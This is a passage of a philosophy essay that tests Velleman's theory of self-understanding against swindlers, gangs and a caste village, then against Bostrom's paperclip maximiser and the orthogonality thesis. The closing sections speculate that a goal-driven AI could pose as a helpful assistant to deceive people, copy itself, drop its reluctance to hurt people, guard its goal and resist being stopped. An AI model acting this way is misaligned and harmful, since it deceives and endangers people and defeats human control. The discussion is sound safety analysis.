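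Velleman could reply that a sincere offer of help would still make more sense than an insincere one. That is true for a farmer who intends to help. But a greedy farmer who cares nothing for strangers would first have to form that intention, and then understand why he was giving up a day's work for a man he would never see again. If he only wants a simple account of himself, he can tell his neighbour that he won't help and stay at home. This is sincere, because it expresses the intention he has. The argument therefore favours candour at best, which is compatible with any degree of selfishness.

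### The practised deceiver

Most liars deal with people who don't know exactly what the liar stands to gain. Suppose a man has spent twenty years taking deposits for roof repairs he never carries out. He has a van with a company name on it and a manner that elderly customers trust. He knows from experience roughly how many of them will pay, so he doesn't get stuck in endless guessing. He doesn't deceive himself either, because he knows he is a swindler pretending to be a roofer.

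The deceiver depends on other people's understanding as much as anyone does. A swindler who poses as a roofer needs a familiar routine to imitate, with an inspection, an estimate and a deposit. He understands his customers' replies because he knows what they believe about him, whether or not it is true. Velleman's argument begins with the benefits of making oneself understood. The swindler gets many of the same benefits by making an invented roofer understood, and his customers wouldn't pay him if they understood who he really was.

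So the step from being understood to being honest fails in his case. A defender of this step might say that lying is hard because he has to remember what he told each customer. But this only gives him a reason to keep his lies few and simple.

A better reply draws on Velleman's account of what people do together, in his essay *Sociality and Solitude* (online at LibreTexts). When two friends look at a painting together, each sees it as something the other also sees, and each knows that the other knows this. When they hang a picture together, each intends to do it with the other. Velleman thinks people enjoy this kind of company and feel lonely without it.

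When a swindler stands in a customer's garden looking up at her roof, she thinks they are working out together how to keep the rain out, and he knows they aren't. If all his dealings are like this, nobody shares his understanding of what he is doing, and he has to make sense of himself without help.

That is a real drawback, but the swindler can avoid much of it by having one accomplice, such as a brother-in-law. Hinchman adds that even accomplices needn't be honest with each other. A swindler who also cheats his brother-in-law can make sense of this from the viewpoint of another accomplice, real or imagined, and so on for as many levels of conspiracy as he can manage.

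Velleman's argument works better against occasional liars. A plumber who cheats one rich customer but is honest with everyone else has to explain the exception, and he would understand himself more easily if he stopped cheating that customer. Most people are probably more like this plumber than like the swindler, so the pressure towards honesty could be widespread.

Communities also have a reason to protect honest scenarios, since people would stop paying deposits if most roofers ran off with them. This gives communities a reason to check up on roofers, but it doesn't give the swindler a reason to mend a roof, because he does best when other roofers are honest. Velleman's conclusion is about ways of life, so it could be true even if every practised swindler understood himself perfectly well.

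### The cruel community

A gang poses a different problem, because its members may be entirely honest with one another. They may keep their promises, divide the takings openly and have familiar scenarios for everything from initiations to funerals. Every step in the argument from self-understanding to honesty can hold inside the gang. The members can also explain robbing outsiders to one another in terms they all understand, so they have real accomplices of the kind that Hinchman's deceiver only has to imagine.

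Gangsters may not even need to deceive outsiders. A protection racket works only if shopkeepers understand what will happen if they don't pay. Velleman himself gives the example of scaring someone away by saying "Scram!", which intimidates because it reveals the speaker's intention to intimidate. A clear threat is transparent. It is also mutual in a way, because the gangster and the shopkeeper understand each other and know that they do, even though the gangster cares nothing for the shopkeeper.

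In a caste society, this openness extends to everyone. Suppose a village forbids people born into certain families to use the main well, and everyone knows the rule, including those families. Velleman says people make their way of life more intelligible when their shared responses follow recognisable kinds and avoid unnecessary exceptions. Caste may be the most recognisable kind in the village, and a rule that makes no exception for sick people is simpler than one that does. The village therefore seems to have the kind of universality that intelligibility supports. Many moral philosophers require more of universality, for instance that people could accept a rule whatever their position under it. Velleman's argument doesn't supply that stronger requirement.

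Velleman's defenders can reply that a society like this is unlikely to be as transparent as it looks. People at the bottom have good reason to hide what they think. A woman who walks three miles for water, and smiles at the family using the well she passes, may be hiding a great deal. If cruelty leads to pretence, and pretence makes people harder to understand, then Velleman's argument counts against many real hierarchies.

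This reply seems right but incomplete. The village could end the pretence either by opening the well to the excluded families or by teaching them that they deserve their exclusion. The second option may disturb other people's understanding of themselves less, because it would leave the rest of village life as it was. The reply also gives outsiders little protection, because a gang doesn't need its victims to take part in its way of life.

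Velleman's essay on LibreTexts suggests another reply. He says that people naturally respond with wonder to one another's personhood, meaning their capacity to think of themselves as inhabitants of the world who are thinking that very thought. He finds this response in love and in the related ways that friends and companions value each other. If the members of a community are free to choose their own way of life, he expects them to favour one in which people can value each other like this. He excludes communities "herded together by powerful individuals or interest groups", and he might say that the village is one of them.

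Perhaps it is. If the village also forbids people of different castes to eat together or marry, some of them presumably want to, which is evidence that they respond to one another as Velleman thinks. But higher-caste villagers can enjoy love and friendship among themselves without giving up the well.

The reply also makes the case against the village depend on something other than the aim of making sense. In the same essay, Velleman says that valuing personhood is rooted in human nature rather than in requirements of pure practical reason. If the villagers open the well because they have come to love people in the excluded families, much of the credit belongs to their affections, as it would to the loan shark's sympathy if he had any.

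The aim at intelligibility might even help to preserve the caste system. Whatever force first established it, each new generation has to make sense of itself with the scenarios it inherits. That gives people a reason to keep those scenarios, as with the traditional gender roles that Hazlett mentions. Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, accepts that local mores can rationally bind the people who live by them even when they conflict with those of other communities.

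### The solitary agent

The swindler and the gangster need other people to understand them, at least in part. But suppose a woman lives alone on an island, grows her own food and hardly ever speaks to anyone. When she mends a fence to keep the goats out, she knows what she is doing, and it wouldn't be any clearer to her if somebody else understood it too. So in her case Velleman's argument fails at its first step.

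Velleman could reply that she owes her ability to live like this to other people. In the essay on LibreTexts, he draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought that children learn to be alone by being alone in someone else's presence. A child plays by himself while a parent does something else nearby. Later he lies in bed, knowing that his parents are talking downstairs and are aware of him. He comes to notice that he is someone who is there, and so learns to keep himself company.

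The woman probably also learned from other people the words she uses to explain herself. But even if she needed others to acquire the ability to understand herself, she may now be able to use it without their help, just as someone who learned to swim by holding his father's hands can later swim without him.

Velleman also thinks that people who enjoy solitude are appreciating their own personhood, and that this strengthens their capacity for friendship and love. It may strengthen hers, but she can enjoy her own company without looking for anyone else's.

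Part of Velleman's case for trustworthiness does apply to the deceiver. She has to plant in spring if she wants to eat in autumn, so she needs to be able to rely on her own plans. His argument for carrying out one's intentions applies to her as fully as to the sincere farmer, because it doesn't depend on other people.

Hinchman adds a condition that also applies to people living alone. He thinks when someone commits herself to a plan, she must expect to make sense to her later self, looking back after she has carried it out. She must not expect to have good reason to regret trusting the self that made the plan, and to ask, "What was I thinking?", though she needn't expect to be pleased with the results, since any action can turn out badly. Like the deceiver's accomplice, this later self provides another viewpoint from which the plan has to make sense.

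The woman on the island could satisfy both Velleman's argument and Hinchman's condition while growing cabbages or while making letter bombs to post on her yearly trip to the mainland. In either case, she would have to keep to her plans and expect to understand, looking back, why she had trusted herself to make them. Hinchman's condition might stop her from making the bombs if she expected to be horrified that she had ever let such a plan guide her, but not if she expected to feel that she had been right to trust herself.

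## How much the defenders claimed

The loan shark, the roofing swindler and the woman with the letter bombs can all make sense to themselves. They are less of a problem for Velleman if he never claimed that the aim of making sense rules such people out, so his defenders can reply that the critics are attacking a claim nobody made. On their account, the aim favours some ends over others, but only weakly.

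The wording of *How We Get Along* supports this reply. Velleman calls practical reasoning "pro-moral", and Katsafanas quotes his remark that certain norms "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". The publisher describes the book as presenting a "Kinda Kantian metaethics" and a middle course between scepticism and rationalism, which fits Velleman's view of himself as standing between Kant and Williams. All this was in print in 2009, several years before Clark, Rees and Bukoski published their objections.

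"Weakly normative" is a convenient label for a position like this, though Velleman's own word is "pro-moral". The label is ambiguous, because a standard can be weak in at least three ways, and the critics' objection affects each differently.

### Three ways to be weak

A reason can be weak because other reasons outweigh it. Drizzle is a reason to stay indoors, even for someone who has a train to catch. If the aim of making sense is weak in this way, everyone has some reason to be decent, although a villain's greed may outweigh it.

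A tendency can be weak because it works slowly and obliges nobody to do anything. People who cross a field every day will gradually wear a fairly straight path through it, but none of them has a duty to straighten it. Perhaps the aim pushes communities towards morality over many generations without giving each member a reason to be moral now.

A standard can also be weak because it governs how people pursue their ends and leaves the choice of ends to them. Efficiency is weak in this way, since a burglar can be as efficient as a nurse.

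The comparison with efficiency is Velleman's own, and it doesn't make the aim of making sense completely neutral between ends. A man with six errands who cares about efficiency may drop the one on the far side of town, but only because of where the other five are. If most of his errands had been on the far side, he would have dropped one near home instead. The aim of making sense counted against the second lender's one scruple in the same way.

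Velleman says that rational agency gradually induces moral ways of life, and he expects results only in the very long run. In the chapter *Theory*, he describes practical reasoning as an "experimental discipline" that nobody can reduce to a syllogism. A person who has to keep trying out ways of living does not yet have a proof that he must live morally.

There is much less support for the claim that every villain has a reason to act morally that his other reasons outweigh. Velleman does speak of a rational pressure on a community's way of life that may not prevail. That sounds like an outweighed reason, but it needn't be pressure on each person in the community. Bukoski takes the opening of the book to offer no guarantee that every agent always has reason to act morally, so some agents may not have even an outweighed one. It is also hard to see where such a reason would come from in Velleman's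 theory. A reason against the loan shark's next visit would have to make the visit harder for him to understand, and nothing about him does.

If the defenders mean that every villain has some reason to stop, the loan shark is a counterexample. If they mean that the aim at intelligibility affects how people pursue their ends but doesn't determine what those ends are, they agree with the critics. Only their claim that communities become more moral over generations, because their members want to make sense to themselves, both goes beyond what the critics accept and survives the objection. A consistent villain doesn't refute that claim, just as a smoker who lives to ninety doesn't refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. But studies of many smokers support the claim about smoking, while nobody has done anything comparable for the claim about communities, and the gang and the caste village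 give some reason to doubt it.

### What a shared motive would prove

In the same book, Velleman also makes the bolder claim that reasons for acting are objective, and that the philosophical analysis of agency can establish their status as reasons "once and for all". He argues that they all depend on the drive towards self-understanding, without which nobody could be an agent. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark quotes this claim and asks whether Velleman's theory of reasons, if granted, would support it.

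Clark points out that even if all agents share the motive, there may be no reasons that hold for all of them. The shared motive allows for such reasons, but what makes sense to an agent may always depend on desires he merely happens to have. Suppose a band starts to play at a wedding. One guest loves dancing and has reason to get up, while another hates it and has reason to slip outside. Both want to do what makes sense to them, but they share no reason for or against dancing.

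Velleman models action on belief, but the standard for belief is the same for everyone. If it is raining, anybody who believes that it is raining meets that standard, because the truth about the rain doesn't depend on who believes it. When people aim at self-understanding, the same action can meet the standard for one person and not for another, because each has a different self to understand.

Clark assumes that Velleman meant only to allow for reasons that bind everyone. A defender might try to supply one, and a promising candidate is the reason to carry out one's own intentions, since anyone who makes plans needs to be able to rely on them. But even if this reason binds every agent, it doesn't favour one end over another, since the woman on the island had it whether she was growing cabbages or making bombs.

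Most of Clark's paper concerns a different doubt, about whether Velleman's theory gives agents a shared motive at all. He illustrates it with people searching for keys and dogs, who need not share an aim.

Someone might like finding things in general, and so take up geocaching, using GPS coordinates to hunt for hidden objects. But a man can look for his lost keys without having this taste. Perhaps an agent can likewise try to make sense in each thing he does without having any general wish to make sense.

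Velleman replies that Clark has added a restriction to the theory. He says the aim in his analysis was always general, as it must be to guide a choice between cooking and going out. Velleman also thinks searching is a misleading comparison. Until a man decides to look for his keys, he may have no aim that concerns finding them, so he fulfils no such aim by staying in his chair. But when he wonders whether to do something, he already aims to do it only if it makes sense, and he can fulfil that aim by not doing it.

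This is a good answer to the doubt about particular aims, at least as an account of what the theory says, but it doesn't settle whether every possible agent fits the theory. Clark suggests a safer claim, which Velleman also accepts, that human beings can't help seeking to understand themselves except when they are asleep, daydreaming or lost in an activity. If Velleman relied on that claim alone, his norms would apply to human beings rather than to agents as such.

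The reply doesn't address the doubt about contingent desires. Velleman says that the standard of intelligibility applies to every action, whatever its purpose. Clark could agree, since the standard applies to both wedding guests, and still ask whether it ever gives them the same reason. Clark allowed in a note that the pro-moral claim doesn't depend on the answer, so defenders can keep that claim and leave the question open. But then they haven't shown that anyone has a reason to be decent that doesn't depend on what he happens to want.

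### An aim that can count against itself

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should care what is constitutive of agency when they could be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the constitutive aim. He argued that if someone needs a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, the aim can't explain why the standard it sets matters.

In *Morality Here and There*, Velleman calls the question "Why should I be an agent?" nonsensical, because "should" has force only for someone who already has an agent's point of view. He has also argued that the aim at intelligibility validates itself. An agent who wonders whether to care about making sense will settle the question as he settles others, by asking what it makes sense for him to think, and Velleman expects the answer to support the aim.

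Bukoski argues that some agents who deliberate exactly as Velleman says they should will conclude that the standard they deliberate by, self-understanding, is unjustified. A committed utilitarian, for example, believes that only happiness ultimately matters. Velleman himself once wrote that people who think of themselves as consequentialists, and so judge acts only by their results, will shun other kinds of reasons as making no sense for them to consider. Since self-understanding isn't happiness, it makes most sense for the utilitarian, given her character, to regard the aim of self-understanding as an arbitrary basis for deciding what to do.

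She might still value self-understanding because people who understand themselves tend to be happier. But then she would value it only as a means, whereas Velleman needs her to accept it as the test of what counts as a reason. Velleman also cannot simply say that she must have made a mistake, because Bukoski reaches his conclusion by applying Velleman's own standard to her.

Defenders can give up self-validation without giving up the aim. Matthew Silverstein, another constitutivist, holds that the norm that constitutes agency has authority whether or not it validates any norm, including itself. This seems right but incomplete. A man who thinks truth is overrated still has false beliefs, and the utilitarian may still have the aim that she considers arbitrary. But she is estranged from it, as the unwilling addict is from her craving, so it is just as doubtful that the aim gives her reasons.

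Her case also shows how little the aim excludes. How well a commitment serves the aim depends on how well it fits the rest of the agent's psychology, even if it is a commitment to treating the aim itself as unimportant.

### One aim and many moralities

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman makes this permissiveness part of his theory. He begins the book by asserting that there is no universally valid morality, only many locally valid ones. People everywhere need to interpret one another, and they do so by converging on ordinary ways of acting and feeling. Different communities converge on different ways, so their members have different reasons.

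Communities can also differ over which ends are available, as well as over which are good. People act under descriptions, such as making an arrest or telling a lie, and Velleman thinks that communities invent these descriptions. In a review of the book, Antti Kauppinen discusses Velleman's example of *vranyo*, a Russian word for an untruth that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe but that listeners have to pretend to believe. An official announcing the triumph of the latest five-year plan might be telling one. An English speaker who has never heard of *vranyo* can't set out to tell one.

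The lectures in *Morality Here and There* go further. Velleman recounts a Sherpa court case in which a man accused another of killing his elder brother. The court had the accused flogged, then both men together, but neither would change his story. They finally threw dice, the accused won, and the accuser paid him a token gift. Velleman says everyone went away satisfied, if not exactly happy. According to the anthropologists he cites, Sherpa courts aim to restore harmony between people who must go on living side by side, and an exact account of who did what would get in the way.

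The same anthropologists report that Sherpas dislike talking about motives. Asked why someone did something, they may answer with a single word or say that nobody can see into other people's heads. Velleman infers that a Sherpa acts for reasons drawn mainly from his role and situation, whereas Kant would have him consult his desires. Velleman concludes that agency requires a commitment to being an agent and some conception of what that involves, but no particular conception. He borrows Kant's theory of action for these lectures instead of defending his own, but if he applied the point to his own theory, communities could differ over what it takes for an action to make sense, as well as over which actions do.

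Velleman doesn't think that anything goes. As Kauppinen explains, he expects human nature to limit the variety, since people everywhere dislike pain, feel disgust and have much the same appetites. He also thinks that cooperation gives communities some reason to prefer helpful attitudes to hostile ones. Both limits are plausible, but they come from human bodies and emotions and from the benefits of working together, not from the bare aim of making sense. At the start of his essay *Sociality and Solitude*, Velleman raises the fear of "moral black holes", places where people draw no distinction like that between right and wrong. His reassurance also depends on human nature, because it relies on people valuing one another's personhood.

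He does allow for moral progress. Some ways of life are better than others in that they make it easier for people to interpret one another. But even if the Western way of life were more advanced, he says in a sentence that Kauppinen quotes, "it cannot provide reasons to the members of communities who follow different ways". This is strong evidence that the weakness he has in mind is that the aim can be used to rank ways of life but doesn't give people in a lower-ranked one a reason to adopt a better one.

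According to Kauppinen, Velleman also accepts that people can pursue aims that nobody around them can interpret. He traces the force of such motives to the need to be interpretable to a minimal community of one, oneself. The grass counter's aim therefore only has to be interpretable to the grass counter.

Kauppinen objects that showing an action to be ordinary doesn't justify it. If the police in some town ordinarily arrest black people brutally, their ordinary way of making arrests is exactly what is wrong. Velleman can reply that people in the town want arrests to serve some purpose, such as keeping the peace, and that brutality defeats it. But Kauppinen points out that this criticism still rests on what people there ordinarily want. If they wanted the arrests to frighten black residents, Velleman would need a different criticism.

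### What modesty costs

In their reply on morality, the defenders restate what Velleman has always said. He never claimed that every agent would have most reason to be good, and a critic who says he did has misread him.

The reply involves a concession about objectivity. In 2009 he wanted to explain how morality could be objective, and by 2013 he was saying that no morality is universally valid. He kept part of the earlier project, since in 2014 he told Clark that he was still deriving an objective practical norm from the aim of action. The two positions are consistent if the only objective norm is to do what makes sense, and everything more specific depends on the agent and his community. But someone who hears that reasons are objective will reasonably expect more, and the critics were entitled to ask for it.

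Other constitutivists claim more than Velleman does. Katsafanas ranks their theories by ambition. The least ambitious derive only a requirement to take the means to one's ends, while the most ambitious, Korsgaard's, tries to derive the core of modern morality. In his summary, Korsgaard starts from the idea that an action must come from the agent as a unified whole. She argues that only Kant's Categorical Imperative, the requirement to act on principles that one could will as universal laws, can fully unify an agent. If she is right, the loan shark is defective as an agent however well his motives agree, a conclusion Velleman can't draw.

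Katsafanas's theory falls between theirs and Street's, at least in how it treats the agents discussed so far. He holds that people who act reflectively aim for an approval of their actions that would survive learning what moved them. Suppose a man thinks he is avoiding a colleague because she is rude, but he is really doing it out of anxiety. If he would stop approving of this once he found out, he wasn't fully active in avoiding her. The unwilling addict fails this test because she already disapproves of taking the drug, whereas on Velleman's theory she might have most reason to take it. The loan shark passes because he knows what moves him and likes it.

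Katsafanas, following Nietzsche, adds that people aim to meet and overcome resistance as well as to get what they want. This gives the would-be barrister a reason to prefer her textbooks to the sofa, which Velleman's theory couldn't guarantee. It would also give a safe-breaker a reason to prefer a difficult safe. Katsafanas's standard therefore favours some ends over others for everyone it applies to, but it favours demanding ends rather than kind ones. He bases it partly on claims about human drives.

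Street's claims were among the most modest. She accepted that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. On her view, as Walden describes it, practical reason as such commits people to very little. Velleman judges the loan shark much as she would, and his position differs from hers mainly in the hope that wanting to make sense will change how people live over time.

In discussing Enoch, Katsafanas points out an advantage of a modest account of action. The more a constitutivist builds into his account, the more easily he can derive norms from it, but the easier it becomes to act without satisfying it. Someone who rejects the Categorical Imperative still seems able to rob a bank on purpose, but it is much harder to imagine someone robbing one on purpose with no idea what he is doing.

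But Katsafanas thinks even Velleman needs more than he has argued for. People know what they are doing when they act intentionally, but that suggests, at most, that they want some understanding of their actions. It doesn't show that they want as much as they can get. A man can want to know about the Second World War and be content with a popular history, and he can be just as easily satisfied about himself. Velleman told Clark that an agent choosing between actions aims at whichever makes more sense, but Katsafanas thinks Velleman hasn't established this.

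Velleman needs people to want more than an adequate understanding of what they do, because otherwise the aim would give them little reason to choose one course over another. The would-be barrister already understands her evenings on the sofa fairly well. If she wants no more than that, she has no reason to give up either her ambition or her laziness. The plumber who cheats one rich customer knows roughly why he does it, and he needn't stop cheating just to understand himself better. The long-run pressure towards morality would weaken too, since it depends on people preferring clearer ways of living to ways they already understand well enough.

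## The machine that wants only paperclips

The last of the six agents comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined machines whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The sand counter clearly resembles Rawls's grass counter. The paperclip maximiser became the famous example because a very capable machine with that goal might use everything within reach, including people, as raw material.

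### More or less any goal

These machines illustrate Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle combine "more or less any final goal" with more or less any degree of intelligence. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, along which possible agents can vary freely.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives, or the processing power to connect its motives with its decisions. A mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

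Bostrom calls these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, thinks at least two of them are strong. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals don't refer to the agent's intelligence and aren't too complex to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could do little to pursue it. The goal of having paperclips is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so neither exception excludes it.

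Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Derek Parfit had described a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be highly intelligent in the thin sense. Calling the paperclip maximiser irrational therefore doesn't contradict the thesis.

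### A paperclip maximiser that wants to make sense

Nobody seems to have applied Velleman's aim to the orthogonality thesis in print. The nearest precedent Armstrong mentions is by A. Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. Gewirth claimed to derive far more from agency than Velleman does. The argument below is an inference from Velleman's theory, which he developed to explain human action.

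Suppose a stationery firm builds a highly intelligent machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and has no other project. Suppose it also has Velleman's aim, so it is inclined to do whatever its psychology and circumstances would best explain.

The machine can certainly have this end. Velleman's aim needs some other motive to work on, and wanting paperclips will do.

The machine also meets the standard while pursuing its end. Suppose it can either build a factory on a meadow or leave the meadow alone. Its desire for paperclips would explain building the factory, but nothing about it would explain leaving the meadow alone, unless it was saving the site for a bigger factory. One could complain that nothing explained the one desire of Gibbard's Caligula. The machine could answer this complaint about its own desire better than most people could, by reading the records of its construction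 and learning that the firm's engineers had rewarded it for making paperclips. It may still see no good in paperclips, but only evaluative intelligibility requires it to see any.

The machine might also know a great deal about ethics. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* points out that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, to write the best papers in moral philosophy without caring about morality. This knowledge need not make its conduct puzzling to it. A lazy person who disapproves of laziness finds her evenings harder to understand because her disapproval has some influence on what she does. If the machine's moral beliefs have no such influence, they wouldn't explain its sparing people, so it has no reason to be puzzled when it doesn't spare them.

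The aim at intelligibility would probably help the machine keep its goal over time. Bostrom argues that agents generally have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals, because a future self that wanted something else would do less to achieve them. Self-understanding gives the machine another reason. Velleman says that people suffer an identity crisis when their self-image begins to disintegrate because it doesn't hang together or doesn't fit their experience. A machine whose memories, plans and factories all concerned paperclips might suffer something similar if it switched its goal to making staples.

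People usually change character slowly, and the overbilling doctor understood himself less well halfway through the change. A machine that could rewrite itself overnight might skip that stage, but it wouldn't necessarily become moral. If it chose a new character in order to understand itself better, it would look for one that was easy to explain, and a character with a single motive is already about as easy to explain as any.

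The aim could even undermine the engineers' precautions. Suppose they had also given the machine a mild reluctance to hurt people that was unconnected with anything else it wanted. Like the scruple of the lender who spared people with small children, the reluctance would be hard to fit with the rest of its psychology, and the machine would understand itself better without it. Bostrom describes another way a machine might lose such a motive. If part of its goals takes a lot of storage or processing and will rarely make a difference, the machine has an instrumental reason to delete that part. A concern for people that affected most of what the machine did would be less likely to be lost in either way.

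### What a refutation would need

Someone who wanted to refute the orthogonality thesis with Velleman's theory would have to prove that anything highly intelligent must aim at making sense of itself, and that this aim rules out certain ends. The proof needn't show that every intelligent machine would end up moral. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals from the weaker claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. The weaker claim would be enough to contradict the thesis.

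A weak standard can't rule out even this machine, whichever kind of weakness the defenders have in mind. If the aim gives the machine a reason against making paperclips, but other reasons outweigh it, the machine can still make them. If the aim gradually makes communities more decent, some of their members may never change. And if the aim governs only how agents pursue their ends, it doesn't exclude any end. Bostrom claims that such a machine is possible, which can be true even if something discourages it.

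If self-understanding counts as a final goal, and every intelligent agent must have it, then no intelligent agent could want only paperclips. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for this small exception, and a machine that wanted both to make paperclips and to know what it was doing would be no less dangerous.

Korsgaard's stronger form of constitutivism would count the paperclip maximiser as a defective agent, but defective agents can exist. Bostrom argues that even if any fully rational agent would understand objective moral facts and be moved by them, a machine could lack whatever faculty this requires and still be excellent at finding means to its ends.

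It is also doubtful that intelligence requires Velleman's aim. Probably the best argument that it does is that a machine planning years ahead has to predict its own later behaviour, much as a person who buys a ticket for next month has to rely on his own plans. But this shows only that self-knowledge is useful to the machine, not that a wish for self-knowledge has to govern everything it does.

Armstrong's arguments for orthogonality add to the doubt. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would obtain rewards better than any other, up to a constant. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, so AIXI could pursue paperclips as effectively as anything else. Armstrong's description doesn't mention AIXI wanting to understand itself.

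Nobody could run AIXI, because it is incomputable. Armstrong therefore imagines giving a similar agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goals, this designer would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society, even with a million years and huge resources.

These arguments show how much a critic of orthogonality has to believe, but they don't prove the critic wrong. If intelligence required an aim at intelligibility, and that aim excluded wanting only paperclips, Armstrong's ideal designer would fail to build such a machine however intelligent the designer was. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

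His argument about oracles is harder to resist. An oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Suppose someone connects one to a machine of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. The ordinary machine asks the oracle what various actions would lead to, then takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together, the two machines are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. This would be true even if the oracle had Velleman's aim, since answering questions could make perfect sense to it.

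Armstrong also suggests building a machine that combines an intelligent agent with a simple mechanism that threatens it. The mechanism counts the paperclips and punishes the agent if there are too few. The agent might care only about its own survival, in which case it would understand why it was making paperclips. So even if no agent could both make sense to itself and want paperclips for their own sake, engineers might still be able to build a machine that relentlessly produced them.

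### Would the machine need anyone else?

The aim at intelligibility could still make some ends less stable. But the pressure towards a shared way of life affects only agents who need others in order to understand themselves, and the paperclip maximiser probably wouldn't need them.

The machine would have to deal with people at first, to order steel, hire drivers and satisfy inspectors, and it would want these people to respond in ways it could understand. The roofing swindler got such responses by presenting people with an invented roofer they could understand, and the machine could do the same by posing as a helpful assistant. Getting an accomplice would also be easier for the machine than it was for him. Bostrom notes that software agents could make exact copies of themselves and might be able to swap memories. If the machine wanted someone to share its understanding of what it was doing,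 it could make a copy that knew the whole plan and had the same goal.

Bostrom does think that dealing with others could lead an agent to change its final goals. If other agents refused to bargain with the machine because they couldn't trust it, it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify this. The change would be real, but the machine would make it to get more paperclips, whether or not it cared about making sense. It would have no reason to change if nobody could inspect its goals or if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

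A machine that got its self-conception from people would be more likely to come under the pressure Velleman describes. Suppose it learned to explain behaviour from human writing and came to think of itself as helpful because its users kept telling it so, like the children who were told they were tidy. If it also had Velleman's aim, it might find it hard to make sense of a passion for paperclips that none of its users could understand. But it would be under pressure to become whatever its users found intelligible, which needn't be good and might even include a passion for paperclips if they all worked for a paperclip company.

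*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that future digital agents could have a lot in common with us simply because we are all agents, whatever we are made of. This resembles a constitutivist argument, but what all agents share may not be enough to make them decent. For instance, the woman on the island and the paperclip maximiser both need to rely on their own plans. *Against Coercion* also holds that a digital agent can redesign itself and remain morally responsible only if the changes develop out of its existing personality, rather than from developers overwriting it. A paperclip maximiser could meet this condition by redesigning itself to make more paperclips.

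### A planner without the aim

Suppose the firm's engineers leave out the aim at intelligibility but keep the machine's skill at prediction and planning. On Velleman's theory, the machine then doesn't perform actions. Its behaviour has a goal, as did the reflex that saved the falling glass, but having a goal isn't enough to make behaviour an action.

The machine's behaviour would be a very unusual reflex, since the machine could buy land through a shell company and hire lawyers to deal with the neighbours. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is much less demanding than Velleman's account of action. An agent has a goal, on this test, if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so if it makes ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. The machine passes this test. Bostrom even allows that a highly intelligent system could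 be so alien that it has nothing clearly like human beliefs and desires.

Constitutivists have a standard reply to people who ask why they should care about the requirements of agency. As Luca Ferrero (2009) outlines it, someone who systematically failed to be guided by these requirements would no longer be an agent, but in a sense we can't help being agents, so the requirements bind us. This reply may work for people, but it doesn't work for a machine that was never an agent in Velleman's sense and doesn't need to become one to make paperclips. Philosophers usually use Enoch's shmagent to test claims about human beings, but this machine would be an actual shmagent.

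*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* places current AI systems in a "no-man's land" because they are powerfully intelligent and goal-directed but not clearly competent enough to count as full agents. This suggests that a system can be good at pursuing goals before it meets the standards philosophers set for agency, but it isn't evidence about Velleman's aim in particular.

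Dung's discussion of moral judgement shows why denying that the machine is an agent wouldn't make it safer. According to a strong form of moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated, or at least having a reason, to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't imply that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to act on it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

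Velleman could similarly say that a machine without the aim at intelligibility wasn't really acting when it turned everyone into paperclips. But unlike a flood, which also doesn't act, the machine would work out how people would try to stop it.

### Two notions of intelligence

Bostrom's notion of intelligence may be too narrow to support the argument that AI could destroy humanity, which is one of the main uses of his thesis. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A machine beyond human control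 would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. For the argument to work, the machine must be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it must be unable to think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can think far enough beyond the game to consider robbing a bank, they ask, why couldn't it also consider whether its goals are worth having?

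They are probably right that the machine could question its goal, but it might still have no motive to give it up. Dung bases his defence of orthogonality on this distinction. A machine that wants only paperclips will normally have no reason to stop wanting them, because stopping would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung gives a simpler example in a summary of his article. If he wants his football team to win, losing that desire would make a win less likely, since he might then join the other team.

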